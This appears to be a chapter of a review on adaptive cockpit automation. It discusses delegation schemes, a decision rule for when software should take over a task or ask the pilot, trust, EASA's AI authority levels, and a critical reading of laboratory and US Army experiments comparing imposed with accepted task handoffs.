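Christopher Miller, who had worked on the helicopter associate, and Raja Parasuraman, the first author of the 1992 report, proposed another arrangement in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They wanted people to direct automation as a supervisor directs a competent subordinate. The supervisor can state a goal and leave the method open, or add limits and detailed steps where they matter. Their prototype, Playbook, was named after the book of plans that a sports team learns so that its captain can start a whole plan with a short call. The person and the software share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so the person can give instructions at whatever level of detail seems right.

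A copilot might tell such a system before takeoff to report every new contact on the route, stay silent near the landing zone, and ask him whenever a position is based on a single sensor. When a threat appears, the software can report it without further instruction. The copilot has still chosen the arrangement, and he can predict most of what the software will do because he set the conditions. This answers much of Billings and Woods's objection while providing help at the moment Rouse was concerned about.

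Delegating a task is itself work, but it can still burden the copilot less than doing the task himself, as some invented figures illustrate. In the earlier example, writing the report took 6 units of effort, and each unit counted for 0.5 on a quiet leg and 3 with a threat ahead, so writing it under threat counted for 18. Suppose that giving the instruction takes 10 units and checking an automatic report takes 1. If the copilot gives the instruction on the quiet leg, it counts for 5, and checking the first report under threat counts for 3, for a total of 8. If he instead waits until the threat appears and then presses a button that takes 2 units, the total is 9.

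On these figures, the effort of delegating is a weak objection. A more serious one is that the copilot may not delegate in time, because he forgets or nothing warns him. Eric Johnson describes the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's distinction between modes of choosing what to do next. In the strategic mode people plan ahead, in the tactical mode they follow familiar patterns, and in the opportunistic mode they respond to whatever stands out. A busy pilot is usually in the tactical or opportunistic mode, but reprogramming a flight management system requires strategic thought. Prinzel gives the example of a copilot who has to reprogram the descent when he should be looking out for other aircraft.

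The copilot has time to think on the ground, so instructions given there avoid this problem. They work less well for events that nobody foresaw, such as a threat beside an improvised landing zone. Instructions that make sense separately can also conflict. If one is to report every contact and another is to stay silent near the landing zone, somebody has to decide which takes priority when a contact appears there. Parasuraman and colleagues raised the same concern about the Navy's Aegis system, where the rules that commanders set could interact in unforeseen ways during combat.

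Delegation cannot remove errors in the software's estimates. A copilot can authorize the system to take the report whenever he is overloaded, but the system still has to judge when that is, and it will raise the same false alarms as before. Miller and Parasuraman supported their proposal with an analogy to human teams and a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed aircraft. These are reasons to test delegation in cockpits, but they do not show that it works there.

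### When a whole task is the wrong unit

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object to treating a task as a package that passes from one owner to another. They argue that designers should start from interdependence, meaning the ways people and machines rely on each other as they work.

Much of the criticism concerns the ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978 from work on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The title of their table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole activities. In the original version of level 6, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. The human therefore has to follow what the computer is doing, but the table includes no step for stopping it. A designer who only moves tasks up and down the scale can easily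 overlook this shared work.

Matthew Johnson's group considers a computer that used to wait for a request but now selects actions by itself. The computer is more independent, but the human can no longer direct its choice or see the options it considered, and so cannot notice when it has missed a good one. The human and machine together may therefore do worse, even though the machine can do more.

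The group analyse such cases by listing what each party needs from the other at each step. Applied to the spot report, their method might produce a table like this:

| Step | What the copilot needs from the software | What the software needs from the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the facts | The threat's position and how reliable it is | Anything he has seen through the window |
| Decide whether to report | A draft, and the reason for sending it now | Whether the crew intends to attack or slip past |
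| Send the report | Who will receive it, and when | Any reason to stay off the radio |
| Follow up | Confirmation, or a warning that sending failed | Corrections |

These needs remain when the software writes the report. If the copilot has seen that the "threat" is a burnt-out vehicle, the report will be wrong unless he can tell the software. The group distinguish dependencies that must be met for the task to go ahead from softer ones that only help, such as a progress report or an unprompted warning. They say their observations suggest that support for the softer kind separates great teams from good ones, though the article presents no data on this.

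Coordination also takes attention. A copilot who cannot spare a second to approve a draft is unlikely to tell the software what he can see through the window. A designer can use the table to work out which item to show first, or to let the copilot correct a position with one touch, but not to decide who should act when there is no time to communicate. Interdependence is therefore a better guide to designing the cooperation around a takeover than to deciding who has the authority to make one.

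### A rule for acting or asking

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated the choice between acting and asking as a problem in decision theory. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he described software that read email messages and could help schedule the meetings they mentioned. The software weighed how likely the user was to want help against the drawbacks of acting, asking and doing nothing. Paterson and Fehling had used similar reasoning for their Mars rover.

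A simplified rule for a takeover needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the pilot wants the takeover, *W* the cost of an unwanted one, *D* the cost of the delay caused by asking, and *A* the cost of answering the question. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because it does harm only if the takeover is unwanted. Asking costs *D* + *A*. The system should therefore act at once when:

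(1 − *p*)*W* < *D* + *A*

If *W* is 10 and *A* is 1, *p* has to exceed 0.9 when delay does no harm, but only 0.5 when the harm from delay is 4. If that harm rises to 9, the system should act under this rule however unlikely the pilot is to want it to, which cannot be right.

The rule is wrong because it counts a loss from delay even when the pilot would have said no. If delay matters only when the pilot wants the takeover, the expected loss from it is *pD*, and the system should act when *p* is greater than (*W* − *A*) / (*W* + *D*).

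| Cost of delay, *D* | Minimum *p*, simple rule | Minimum *p*, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.47 |

Even the corrected rule is demanding, as the hypothetical triggers from the discussion of false alarms show. Only 16% of the single trigger's takeovers were warranted. If pilots want help exactly when they need it, *p* is 0.16, too low for acting at once in any row of the table. When two independent triggers had to agree, *p* rose to 0.78, which would justify acting at once when the penalty for delay is 4 or more, but not when the software can wait without loss. Better triggers could therefore do as much as greater urgency to justify an imposed takeover.

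When *p* is as low as 0.16, it may be best for the system to leave the task alone without asking, an option that Horvitz's method includes and this simplified rule does not. Pilots would soon find it a nuisance to be asked several times an hour about help they do not want.

The burden of asking, *A*, is also unlikely to stay at 1. If it rises to 3 for a busy copilot, the corrected threshold at *D* = 4 falls from 0.64 to 0.5, which is Rouse's argument in numerical form. Lasting damage to trust raises the threshold. Suppose an unwanted takeover makes the copilot check the next five messages, and each check adds 1 to *W*, bringing it to 15. With *A* back at 1, the threshold rises to 0.74, so a system that counts only the immediate harm will take over too often.

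Some of the rule's omissions are harder to fix by adding another number. A pilot may want to keep a task he is about to fail at, so applying the rule can satisfy his wishes and still produce a bad result. The rule also gives no special weight to the fact that the pilot, unlike the software, will have to answer for the outcome.

### How one takeover could change trust

The rule treats trust as a single quantity, but Lee and See give it three bases (performance, process and purpose). The same event can change these in different directions, for example when the associate sends an accurate spot report without asking while the copilot is using the sensors.

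If he later sees that the report was correct, he has one more reason to trust the software's performance. He may trust its process less, because ten minutes earlier it left him a report that seemed similar, and he cannot tell what changed. He may also conclude that its purpose was to relieve him at a bad moment, or that the designers did not think he could be relied on. A short message explaining the takeover could improve his view of both process and purpose without making the report any more accurate.

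The pilot can also learn from a mistaken takeover. If the software reports a nonexistent threat and the display shows that it misclassified a hard turn as evasion, he should trust its performance less. But he now understands the process better and can watch for the same error in later turns. He may end up relying on the system in level flight and checking it during manoeuvres, which is closer to calibrated trust than relying on it everywhere. Without the explanation, he may stop trusting it altogether.

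The pilot has to notice either event to gain anything from it. A takeover draws his attention away from the task, so he misses evidence of how well the software does it. He could come to trust the software only because he has never looked closely enough to see an error. Eric Johnson says people who have no sound basis for judging automation often trust it too much or too little. Others then blame "human error", although the cause is how the designers divided the work.

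Frequent false alarms can damage trust quickly. Parasuraman and colleagues cite the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are too close to the terrain and at first gave so many false alarms that it lost credibility. A false takeover may well damage trust more than a false warning, because besides briefly distracting the pilot it can change what the aircraft or its radio does. Experiments that compare imposed takeovers with accepted ones could test this.

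Pilots can trust a system's competence without accepting its authority to act, or accept its authority despite doubting its competence. A copilot may believe that the software writes better reports than he does and still object to it sending them unasked, because a transmission might reveal the aircraft's position and he would have to answer for it. Another copilot may think its reports are mediocre but let it send them when the aircraft is under threat, because a rough report is better than none. The first copilot might still object if the reports became more accurate, but being able to cancel a transmission might satisfy him at once.

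Researchers can easily confuse pilots' belief that a computer is capable with their willingness to let it act. In remarks quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, Rouse recalled that when he and his co-workers first described adaptive automation to pilots in 1974 and 1975, the reactions ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots "quite positive but still conservative". They may have come to think computers were more capable, or become more willing to let them act, but Rouse's remarks don't show which. The same ambiguity arises when researchers survey pilots only about whether they trust a system.

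### Where EASA places authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to turn these questions into guidance for manufacturers. The latest version is the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, released for comment. It keeps the previous issue's Level 1, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which AI cooperates or collaborates with one. It adds material on Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. In September 2026, EASA still described Issue 03 as proposed in a paper it presented to the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

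Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, quotes EASA as saying that it classifies AI systems by "their level of authority", with safety impact as an additional criterion. An unofficial guide, *easa ai concept paper*, divides Level 2 into cooperation, where the AI helps a person reach a goal, and collaboration, where the two pursue a shared goal. According to the guide, the human remains predominantly responsible even in collaboration, while Level 3 AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

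An associate that offers to take the spot report and waits for an answer fits Level 2. One that offers on a quiet leg but acts without asking when a missile approaches is harder to classify, because its authority changes during the flight. For that task it briefly resembles Level 3, although the pilots are still in the cockpit and responsible for the aircraft. Matthew Johnson's group made the same criticism of the older scale, arguing that autonomy depends on the task and the situation, so a single level may describe a whole system badly.

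The levels are also entering regulation. EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal would help the industry prepare for requirements on Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

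## Laboratory experiments on whether machine-timed reallocation helps

Reallocating tasks between crew and machine is worthwhile only if the crew then perform better. Rouse's argument for system initiative implies that people should perform better when a machine relieves them of a task as they approach their limit. The US Navy began a programme of experiments on this around 1990.

### Several tasks at once

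In most of the experiments, the participant sits at a computer and does several simple tasks at once, each resembling part of a pilot's work. NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which the Navy's researchers adapted, has three tasks. The tracking task is to keep a drifting marker on target. The monitoring task is to watch dials for the temperature and pressure of two engines and respond when a reading goes out of range. The fuel task is to switch pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right level. The software can take over any of these tasks for part of the session. Researchers then compare the participant's performance with that under fully manual control or under automation that never changes.

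*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of seven papers from the Navy's work, includes a typical experiment. Twenty-four non-pilots completed four half-hour sessions with three tasks: tracking, monitoring and a fuel task. In each session they did all three by hand for ten minutes, the software ran one for the next ten, and then they did all three by hand again. While the software ran the fuel task, scores on the other two tasks rose by 0.49 of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average performer to about the 69th percentile. The gains were 0.30 when the software did the tracking and 0.27 when it did the monitoring, and they shrank as people practised.

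This shows only that two tasks are easier than three. The machine took over after ten minutes for everyone, whether or not they were overloaded, and an ordinary autopilot would give the same relief. To support dynamic allocation, an experiment has to show either that moving a task works better than leaving it with the machine, or that the timing of the move matters.

### Handing a task back to keep people watching

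The best evidence against leaving a task with the machine comes from monitoring tasks. In another of the Navy's experiments, software monitored the engine dials but missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch. They caught only about 32% of these, compared with more than 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the dials without the software. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes. Pilots did better than non-pilots, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70% to 55%.

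Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily giving people the dials back would improve their later monitoring of the software. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks. One group got the dials back for the fifth block, because the researchers expected everyone's monitoring to have slipped by then. Members of a second group got them back only if their own detection rate had been poor. Both methods improved monitoring after the software resumed the task.

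Morrison's collection gives figures from an early account of this work, with 18 non-pilots. Two groups regained the dials for a manual block, and a third never did. All three began by detecting about 35% of the failures. After the manual block, the first two groups averaged about 62%. Their advantage faded over the following blocks, but in a further experiment a second manual block renewed it. Experienced pilots also benefited.

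The effect is large, but the machine produced it by giving people more work. An associate based on this result would return tasks to the copilot during a quiet leg. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the associate should take over the copilot's spot report when a threat appears.

It also gives little reason to tailor the timing to the individual. Both groups benefited about equally, so a timer might do as well as a system that measures each pilot. However, one account of the experiment puts the cut-off for the second method at 57% detection. Detection averaged around 35%, so most people in that group probably fell below the cut-off and got the same manual block as everyone in the first group. Eighteen people in three groups are also too few to reveal a modest difference.

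### Taking a task when a target appears

Another experiment in Morrison's collection supports Rouse's view that the machine should initiate the reallocation. Participants could turn on automation whenever they wanted. Early on, those managing their fuel worst used it most, but later, when they were tired, the people doing badly seldom used it.

Scallen and Hancock (2001), in *Implementing adaptive function allocation*, tested machine-timed reallocation in a flight simulation with tracking, monitoring and target identification. Pilots' tracking predictably got worse when a target first appeared on the surface. The software reallocated work based on both mission events and the pilot's performance, and this countered the decline. Pilots also did better at monitoring, which the software did not reallocate, and judged the passage of time more accurately, which psychologists often treat as a sign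 of spare attention.

This is closer to the spot report, where a threat also creates a sudden extra demand. Scallen and Hancock concluded that a trigger should combine performance with mission events. But tracking dipped at a known moment, so a rule based only on when the target appeared might have prevented much of the dip.

The results were less favourable when the software took over only part of the tracking task, because pilots' tracking then became more variable. Dividing a task can add the work of deciding who is responsible for what. When the Navy's researchers split the monitoring of the engine dials between person and machine, participants rated their workload higher, since they had to notice each signal and then decide whether it was theirs to answer.

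A cleaner division of tasks between pilot and software can work better. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, gave 12 pilots a similar set of tasks in a single-seat simulator. In some runs the software found targets, identified them and released the weapon. In others the pilot released the weapon and the software did the rest. Pilots tracked more accurately with either arrangement than when they did everything by hand, but they responded faster to warning lights and gauges when they kept the release than when the software did all the targeting. Even with full automation, they still had to think about the targeting task, because Hancock had told them they would have to report how many targets the software had destroyed correctly.

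### The amount of automation and the kind

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, asked whether the length of time a computer helps with a task matters more than the kind of help it gives. People performed a changing control task while also watching a gauge. The computer helped with the main task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and the researchers also tested fully manual and fully automated control. A dissertation with a nearly identical design, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, tested 30 people and five kinds of help. These ranged from "batch processing", in which the computer carries out actions the person has chosen, to full automation.

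The kind of help largely determined how well people did the main task and how much they understood of the situation. Kaber and Endsley found that people performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels, where person and computer shared more of the decisions, improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The time spent under automation mattered more for how hard the main task felt and how well people watched the gauge. They watched it better as the computer's share of the time grew.

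Longer automated time was better overall, but the kind of help that produced the best performance did not do so at the longest automated time. A designer therefore can't find the best kind of automation in one experiment and the best duration in another, and expect the combination to be best. Greater situation awareness did not bring better performance, so a display or allocation that improves one may leave the other unchanged.

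Kaber and Endsley varied how long the automation helped, but not whether the help came when a particular person needed it. Their results can inform how much work to automate, but they cannot justify using workload to trigger the automation.

### Yoked controls and brain signals

To separate the effect of timing from the effect of relief, experimenters need a yoked control, a second participant who gets the same changes as the first regardless of his own state. Suppose the software takes over tracking from one participant in minutes 4, 9 and 15 because her brain signals suggest that she is working hard. It takes over tracking from her yoked partner at the same times, whatever his signals suggest. Both get the same relief and the same number of interruptions. If the roles were assigned at random and she performs better, the likely reason is that the changes matched her state.

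Alan Pope, Lawrence Prinzel, Frederick Freeman and their co-workers at NASA and Old Dominion University used this method with the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. One of their measures of engagement, which Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System*, describe, compares activity in three frequency bands:

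engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta activity tends to be stronger when a person is alert, and alpha and theta activity when the person is relaxed or drowsy. With invented values of 10 for beta, 12 for alpha and 8 for theta, the index is 10 / (12 + 8), or 0.5. If only beta changes, rising to 15, the index becomes 0.75. The software can take over tracking when the index is high and hand it back when the index is low, which should keep the person moderately engaged.

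Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, randomly assigned 36 people to an adaptive group, a yoked group or another control group. In the adaptive group, each person's own EEG controlled when the tracking task switched. This group tracked more accurately and reported less workload than the yoked group, so the timing of the switches seems to have mattered as well as the relief from the task.

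The comparison may still exaggerate the benefit of good timing. A yoked participant can lose the task just as he has settled into it and get it back when he is struggling, so the adaptive group could have performed better partly because bad timing hurt the yoked group. A regular schedule that participants knew in advance would be harder to beat, and much cheaper to build into a cockpit than an EEG.

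Adaptive allocation may also help only when workload is very low or very high. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, cite a 1997 experiment, by a team that included Prinzel and Freeman, in which it significantly improved performance only under those conditions. This result fits Rouse's argument. On an ordinary leg, where workload is moderate, an associate that responds to every change in the copilot's state may interrupt him without any benefit.

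### The costs of switching

After a handback, a pilot needs time to find out where the task stands. A copilot who regains a half-written spot report has to read it before he can finish it, and the threat may have moved since the software began writing. Researchers can easily miss this lag if they average performance over a long period. Suppose a person makes twice his usual error for ten seconds after regaining a task. This raises his average error by less than 2% over a ten-minute manual block, by 17% over one minute, and by 67% over 15 seconds.

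The Navy's experiment with ten-minute blocks found no significant drop in performance when people got a task back. Their scores were on average 3.75% better than before the automation took over, probably because they had practised. This counts against a lasting loss of skill, but a lag of a few seconds would hardly have shown up.

Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994), in *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, used much shorter cycles. Six experienced pilots flew nine five-minute trials in which tracking switched between pilot and software every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Tracking got worse as the cycles got longer, whereas a long lag should have made the 15-second cycle the worst. Fuel management and monitoring stayed about the same.

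Tracking may be unusually easy to resume, because the display shows everything the pilot needs. The switches also came at regular intervals, so the pilots could prepare for them. If the software left the marker on target at each handback, errors would have little time to build up during a short manual stretch, and the 15-second cycle could look best even if switching did not help the pilots.

In another of the Navy's experiments, the software took over tracking for two minutes at a time, with 3 to 10 switches in a 20-minute session. Here, by contrast, people performed worse the more switches there were. The analysis was preliminary, and in half of the sessions participants chose when to call on the software. People who were struggling may have called on it more often, in which case poor performance caused some of the switching.

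Very long cycles avoid frequent interruptions but bring back the monitoring problem. When the software performed a task for 40 minutes, people became steadily worse at noticing its failures. Ten minutes of manual work restored their performance, but it declined again at about the same rate during another 40 minutes of automation.

The best interval probably depends on how much the task's current state depends on what happened earlier. In the fuel task, whether a pump should be running depends on the tanks and the other pumps, so a person who takes back this task has more to catch up on than one who takes back tracking. The Navy's researchers found that people supervised such changing tasks worse than stable ones, and benefited more from periods of doing them manually. Display design also matters. In a study that Morrison's collection cites, people returned to manual control more easily with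 an interface that let them act directly on the objects it showed.

Many of these experiments warned participants before a task moved, so a surprise handback in flight could harm performance more than the laboratory results suggest. Vogl and colleagues recommend ample warning in aircraft.

### From the laboratory to the cockpit

The multitask experiments assign people to schedules at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in performance to the schedule, at least for those tasks and people. Few flight trials can match this. The Navy's pilots also showed the same pattern as its students and other non-pilots, which makes it less likely that the monitoring results reflect inexperience.

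But participants in these experiments were in no danger of a real crash. If McDaniel was right about critical functions, a takeover that frees attention in the laboratory could free very little in the air. The laboratory software also failed often enough for researchers to measure detection within a session. Aircraft software may go months between failures, and a crew that has not seen one for a year may be even slower to notice it. Participants used the system for hours at most, and the Navy's 24 non-pilots already gained less from automation by their later sessions. It is unknown whether any benefit would remain after a year of daily use.

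*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found, from limited research, that adaptive automation helped people recognise failures and recover from them. These findings support adaptive systems as a whole, but they do not establish that the timing of reallocation produced the improvement, and most of the older experiments varied several things besides timing.

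Dynamic function allocation has been slow to move into working aircraft. In *Dynamic task allocation in operational systems*, Johnson, Oman and colleagues (2014) noted that researchers had studied it in laboratories but did not know how operational systems used it. They proposed an airliner's two pilots as a model, since one flies while the other monitors and they can swap roles.

More recent work has concentrated on better tools. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) present STAR-SKY, a simulation for studying how tasks should move between people and machines. Its designers, from Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, want to account for factors including workload and fatigue. They report benchmark data from a small preliminary trial. These data measure how people perform in the simulation,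 but they don't test whether a workload trigger beats a fixed schedule. A 2025 US Army experiment bears mainly on whether the system should ask before it takes a task.

Software could time handbacks better if it could forecast how well a person will cope with them. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) studied this in simulated air traffic control in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, using operators' workload, fatigue and trust as possible predictors. An associate with a reliable forecast could hand the spot report back while the copilot could still manage it, or keep it until he was ready.

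## Experiments that compare imposed takeovers with accepted ones

When an associate estimates that the copilot is overloaded, it can take over the spot report or offer to do so. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared these two approaches in an experiment with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues call an imposed takeover a "forced handoff" and an accepted one a "voluntary handoff" in their November 2025 report, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*.

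The pilots sat at a desktop computer and did four tasks at once. Three were the tracking, monitoring and fuel tasks from the earlier multitask experiments, except that the monitoring task used warning lights instead of engine dials. The fourth was to retune a radio when they heard their callsign. Each pilot completed four ten-minute blocks. The software imposed its takeovers in two blocks and only suggested them in the other two. For each method, a panel showed the software's reasoning in one block but not in the other.

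The researchers had given each of 192 combinations of tasks a workload score, using a model of how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. The software used these scores, rather than measurements from the pilots, to decide when to act. It looked up the score for the current combination and used the script to project the score five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose removal would reduce workload the most. When the score fell below a lower threshold, it picked a task to give back. In the blocks with accepted takeovers, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest handing a task over, or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided.

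This trigger could not get the scenario wrong, as a cockpit system might by classifying a hard turn as evasion. It could still be wrong about an individual, since a struggling pilot and a relaxed one got the same score for the same tasks. The researchers deliberately made the automation mediocre, setting it to score about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better. Handing over everything was therefore a poor strategy, and pilots had good reason to monitor the software.

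### What changed when the software asked first

Performance differed most on the radio task, the closest of the four to a spot report. Scores averaged 69 out of 100 with accepted takeovers and 44 with imposed ones. The imposed average was below the 60% that every pilot had to reach on each task in training before the experiment. Scores on the other three tasks did not differ reliably.

Vogl and colleagues think imposed takeovers disrupted the radio work. This is plausible, because a pilot who gets the radio back halfway through a message has missed the first half. But pilots who had a choice may also have left the radio with the software for long stretches. Its target of 80% was well above 44%, so the automation would then account for part of the higher score. Knowing how long the software ran the radio in each block would help to separate these explanations.

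The pilots' workload ratings did not support the main argument for imposing takeovers, which is that a busy pilot cannot spare the attention to answer a question. On the TLX questionnaire, workload averaged about 61 out of 100 with accepted takeovers and 62 with imposed ones. Pilots also rated their workload every 30 seconds on a scale from 1 to 10, and these ratings averaged 5.1 with accepted takeovers and 5.5 with imposed ones. Neither difference was reliable.

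These workloads are moderate, however, and Rouse's argument concerns people who are close to their limit. A pilot who rates his workload at 5 out of 10 can probably spare a glance at a red switch. The experiment therefore shows that pilots could handle being asked at moderate workload, but it provides little evidence about a copilot who is avoiding a missile.

To test for effects on trust, the researchers combined questionnaire answers, eye-tracking and use of the automation in a single statistical test. Taken together, these measures differed between the two kinds of takeover (p = .002). The method of takeover accounted for about a third of the variation in the combined result (effect size .34), after setting aside stable differences between pilots. The panel had no reliable effect on trust (p = .098).

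This result came mostly from differences in how long pilots looked at the fuel, warning-light and radio tasks while the software was running them. They spent less time looking at these tasks when they had accepted the takeover. The trust questionnaire contributed little. Pilots rated the system's performance at 4.2 out of 7 with accepted takeovers and 4.0 with imposed ones, and they rated their understanding of it at 5.1 with both.

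The researchers also tested the seven trust measures one by one. If nothing had changed, seven independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the measure of looking at the fuel task was still significant, and only narrowly (p = .049).

The report also says that accepted takeovers significantly increased reliance, meaning the share of time pilots left the task to the automation. But the separate test of reliance found no significant difference (p = .475). Reliance is also hard to compare between the two methods because the software set the level of reliance in the imposed blocks.

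### Whether looking less means trust

While the software ran the fuel task, pilots' looking at that task averaged about 13% on the report's measure when they had accepted the takeover and 26% when it was imposed. Vogl and colleagues treat less looking as a sign of more trust. A pilot who believes the software can manage the fuel has less need to watch it, just as a copilot may stop rereading the software's spot reports after twenty accurate ones.

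But a pilot who has forgotten about the fuel also looks at it less. In the Navy's experiments, people who left the engine dials to software caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed. Judged only by how often they look, a pilot who neglects the automation would probably appear more trusting than one who checks it sensibly. The Army's software made frequent mistakes, so some of the extra looking in the imposed blocks may have been sensible checking.

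In the imposed blocks, pilots may also have looked at the fuel task for reasons other than doubt about how well the software managed it. A task could come back to them at any moment without their agreement, so they had reason to keep track of the fuel levels in case they had to take over. They may also have looked at a task to find out whether it was still theirs.

The report counts frequent looks at the tracking and fuel tasks as a sign of good situation awareness, because those tasks change quickly. When the software is running those tasks, however, the report also counts time spent looking at them as a sign of low trust. A glance at the fuel tanks could therefore raise a pilot's awareness score and lower his trust score.

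The measure may also depend on how long the software managed the task. The report defines it as the proportion of looking time spent monitoring a task while it was automated. Suppose that a pilot looks at the fuel gauges equally often whether he or the software is managing the fuel. If the software manages it for two minutes out of ten, 20% of his looking at the gauges happens under automation. If it does so for four minutes, the figure is 40%, although his behaviour has not changed. If the researchers calculated the measure this way and did not adjust for the length of each takeover, those lengths could explain part of the difference.

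The researchers say that accepted takeovers produced better-calibrated trust. Calibrated trust has to follow performance, but the automation performed at the same level throughout, so the experiment did not test calibration. An experimenter could test it by making the automation excellent at the fuel task in one block and poor in another, then checking whether pilots watched it more closely when it was poor. Counting how many of its errors they noticed would help distinguish trust from neglect.

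Questionnaires have a different weakness. The Army's pilots filled one in after each ten-minute block, by which time they had seen the software both succeed and fail. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants rated their trust after every trial. Failures changed trust more than successes did, and a failure lowered trust more when the final outcome was bad. A success raised trust more when participants had failed at the task themselves.

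These results suggest that people judge automation partly by outcomes that depend on luck. If the software puts an enemy in the wrong valley and another crew spots the mistake, the copilot may lose only a little trust, but he may lose far more if the same error sends an aircraft into danger. A rating at the end of a block averages over such events, so two pilots can give the same answer after very different experiences. The Army's questionnaire result is therefore compatible with short-lived changes in trust, but it is not evidence of them.

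### Knowing which tasks the software has

Accepted takeovers had a clearer advantage in pilots' knowledge of the situation. At intervals the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screen and asked pilots questions about perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of Endsley's model. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension scores with accepted takeovers were 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it. With imposed takeovers, they were 0.70 without the panel and 0.57 with it. The difference between accepted and imposed takeovers was statistically significant (p < .001).

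The report gives one example of a comprehension question. It asked pilots which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. Pilots who threw the switches themselves would find this much easier to answer, because they could remember their own actions without understanding the fuel system any better.

Questions about the automation could account for the whole gap in comprehension scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the score came from these questions and half from questions about the state of the tasks. If pilots scored 0.97 on the automation questions after accepted takeovers and 0.57 after imposed ones, and 0.70 on the task questions in both cases, their overall scores would be 0.835 and 0.635, which are the averages the Army found.

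This would still be a useful result, though a narrower benefit than a better understanding of the battle. Not knowing whether the software has sent the spot report is a classic automation surprise, and asking the copilot first seems to reduce that risk.

Pilots scored higher on perception with imposed takeovers (0.64) than with accepted ones (0.56, p = .020). The sample perception question asked which warning lights were on. Pilots also looked back at the tracking task more often in the imposed blocks, which the researchers treat as evidence of better awareness. Deciding whether to accept suggestions may have taken some attention away from the instruments, but the experiment did not test this.

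Projection showed no overall difference between the two methods (p = .760). The report nevertheless states in its design recommendations that accepted takeovers preserve both comprehension and projection. The separate tests support only the claim about comprehension.

### Whether to display the system's reasoning

The visible panel showed the current workload estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act. It also gave pilots some influence over how the software made its decisions, so any difference between the visible and hidden panels could reflect that influence as well as the information shown.

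According to the report's summary, the panel increased workload and worsened multitasking and monitoring of the warning lights, while hiding the panel improved comprehension and projection. The summary recommends that Army aircraft hide such information by default and show it in training, in quieter phases of flight or when the pilot asks.

The report's table of average results does not fit most of this. For multitasking and monitoring, the table uses negative numbers, so that a higher value means more workload. Without the minus signs, a higher value means better performance on every row:

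| Measure | Panel hidden, imposed | Panel hidden, accepted | Panel visible, imposed | Panel visible, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light monitoring | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

On average, pilots did better at multitasking, monitoring and projection when they could see the panel. These differences were statistically reliable, and the effect on multitasking was very large (effect size .92). When the researchers tested each workload measure separately, the panel reliably affected only multitasking and monitoring. The pilots' TLX ratings were almost identical, at 61.4 without the panel and 61.0 with it.

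Pilots' comprehension was better with the panel hidden, as the summary says, and they also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks more often. But the summary's claims about multitasking, monitoring and projection are the opposite of what the averages show, and the report's conclusion says at one point that visible displays support projection. Until the researchers resolve these contradictions, the experiment is weak evidence for hiding an associate's reasoning from its crew.

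The results on projection need careful interpretation whichever version is right. The sample question was how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload. A pilot could answer this well by keeping track of a 30-second cycle, but that has little in common with predicting where an enemy will be in two minutes.

A panel may save a pilot from wondering why a task has moved, but it is also one more thing to read. The Army laboratory's 2024 review recommended that automation clearly explain its decisions to pilots, especially when tasks are transferred. Vogl and colleagues based that advice largely on older work on automation, including Sheridan's and Billings's, so the later experiment was a chance to test it.

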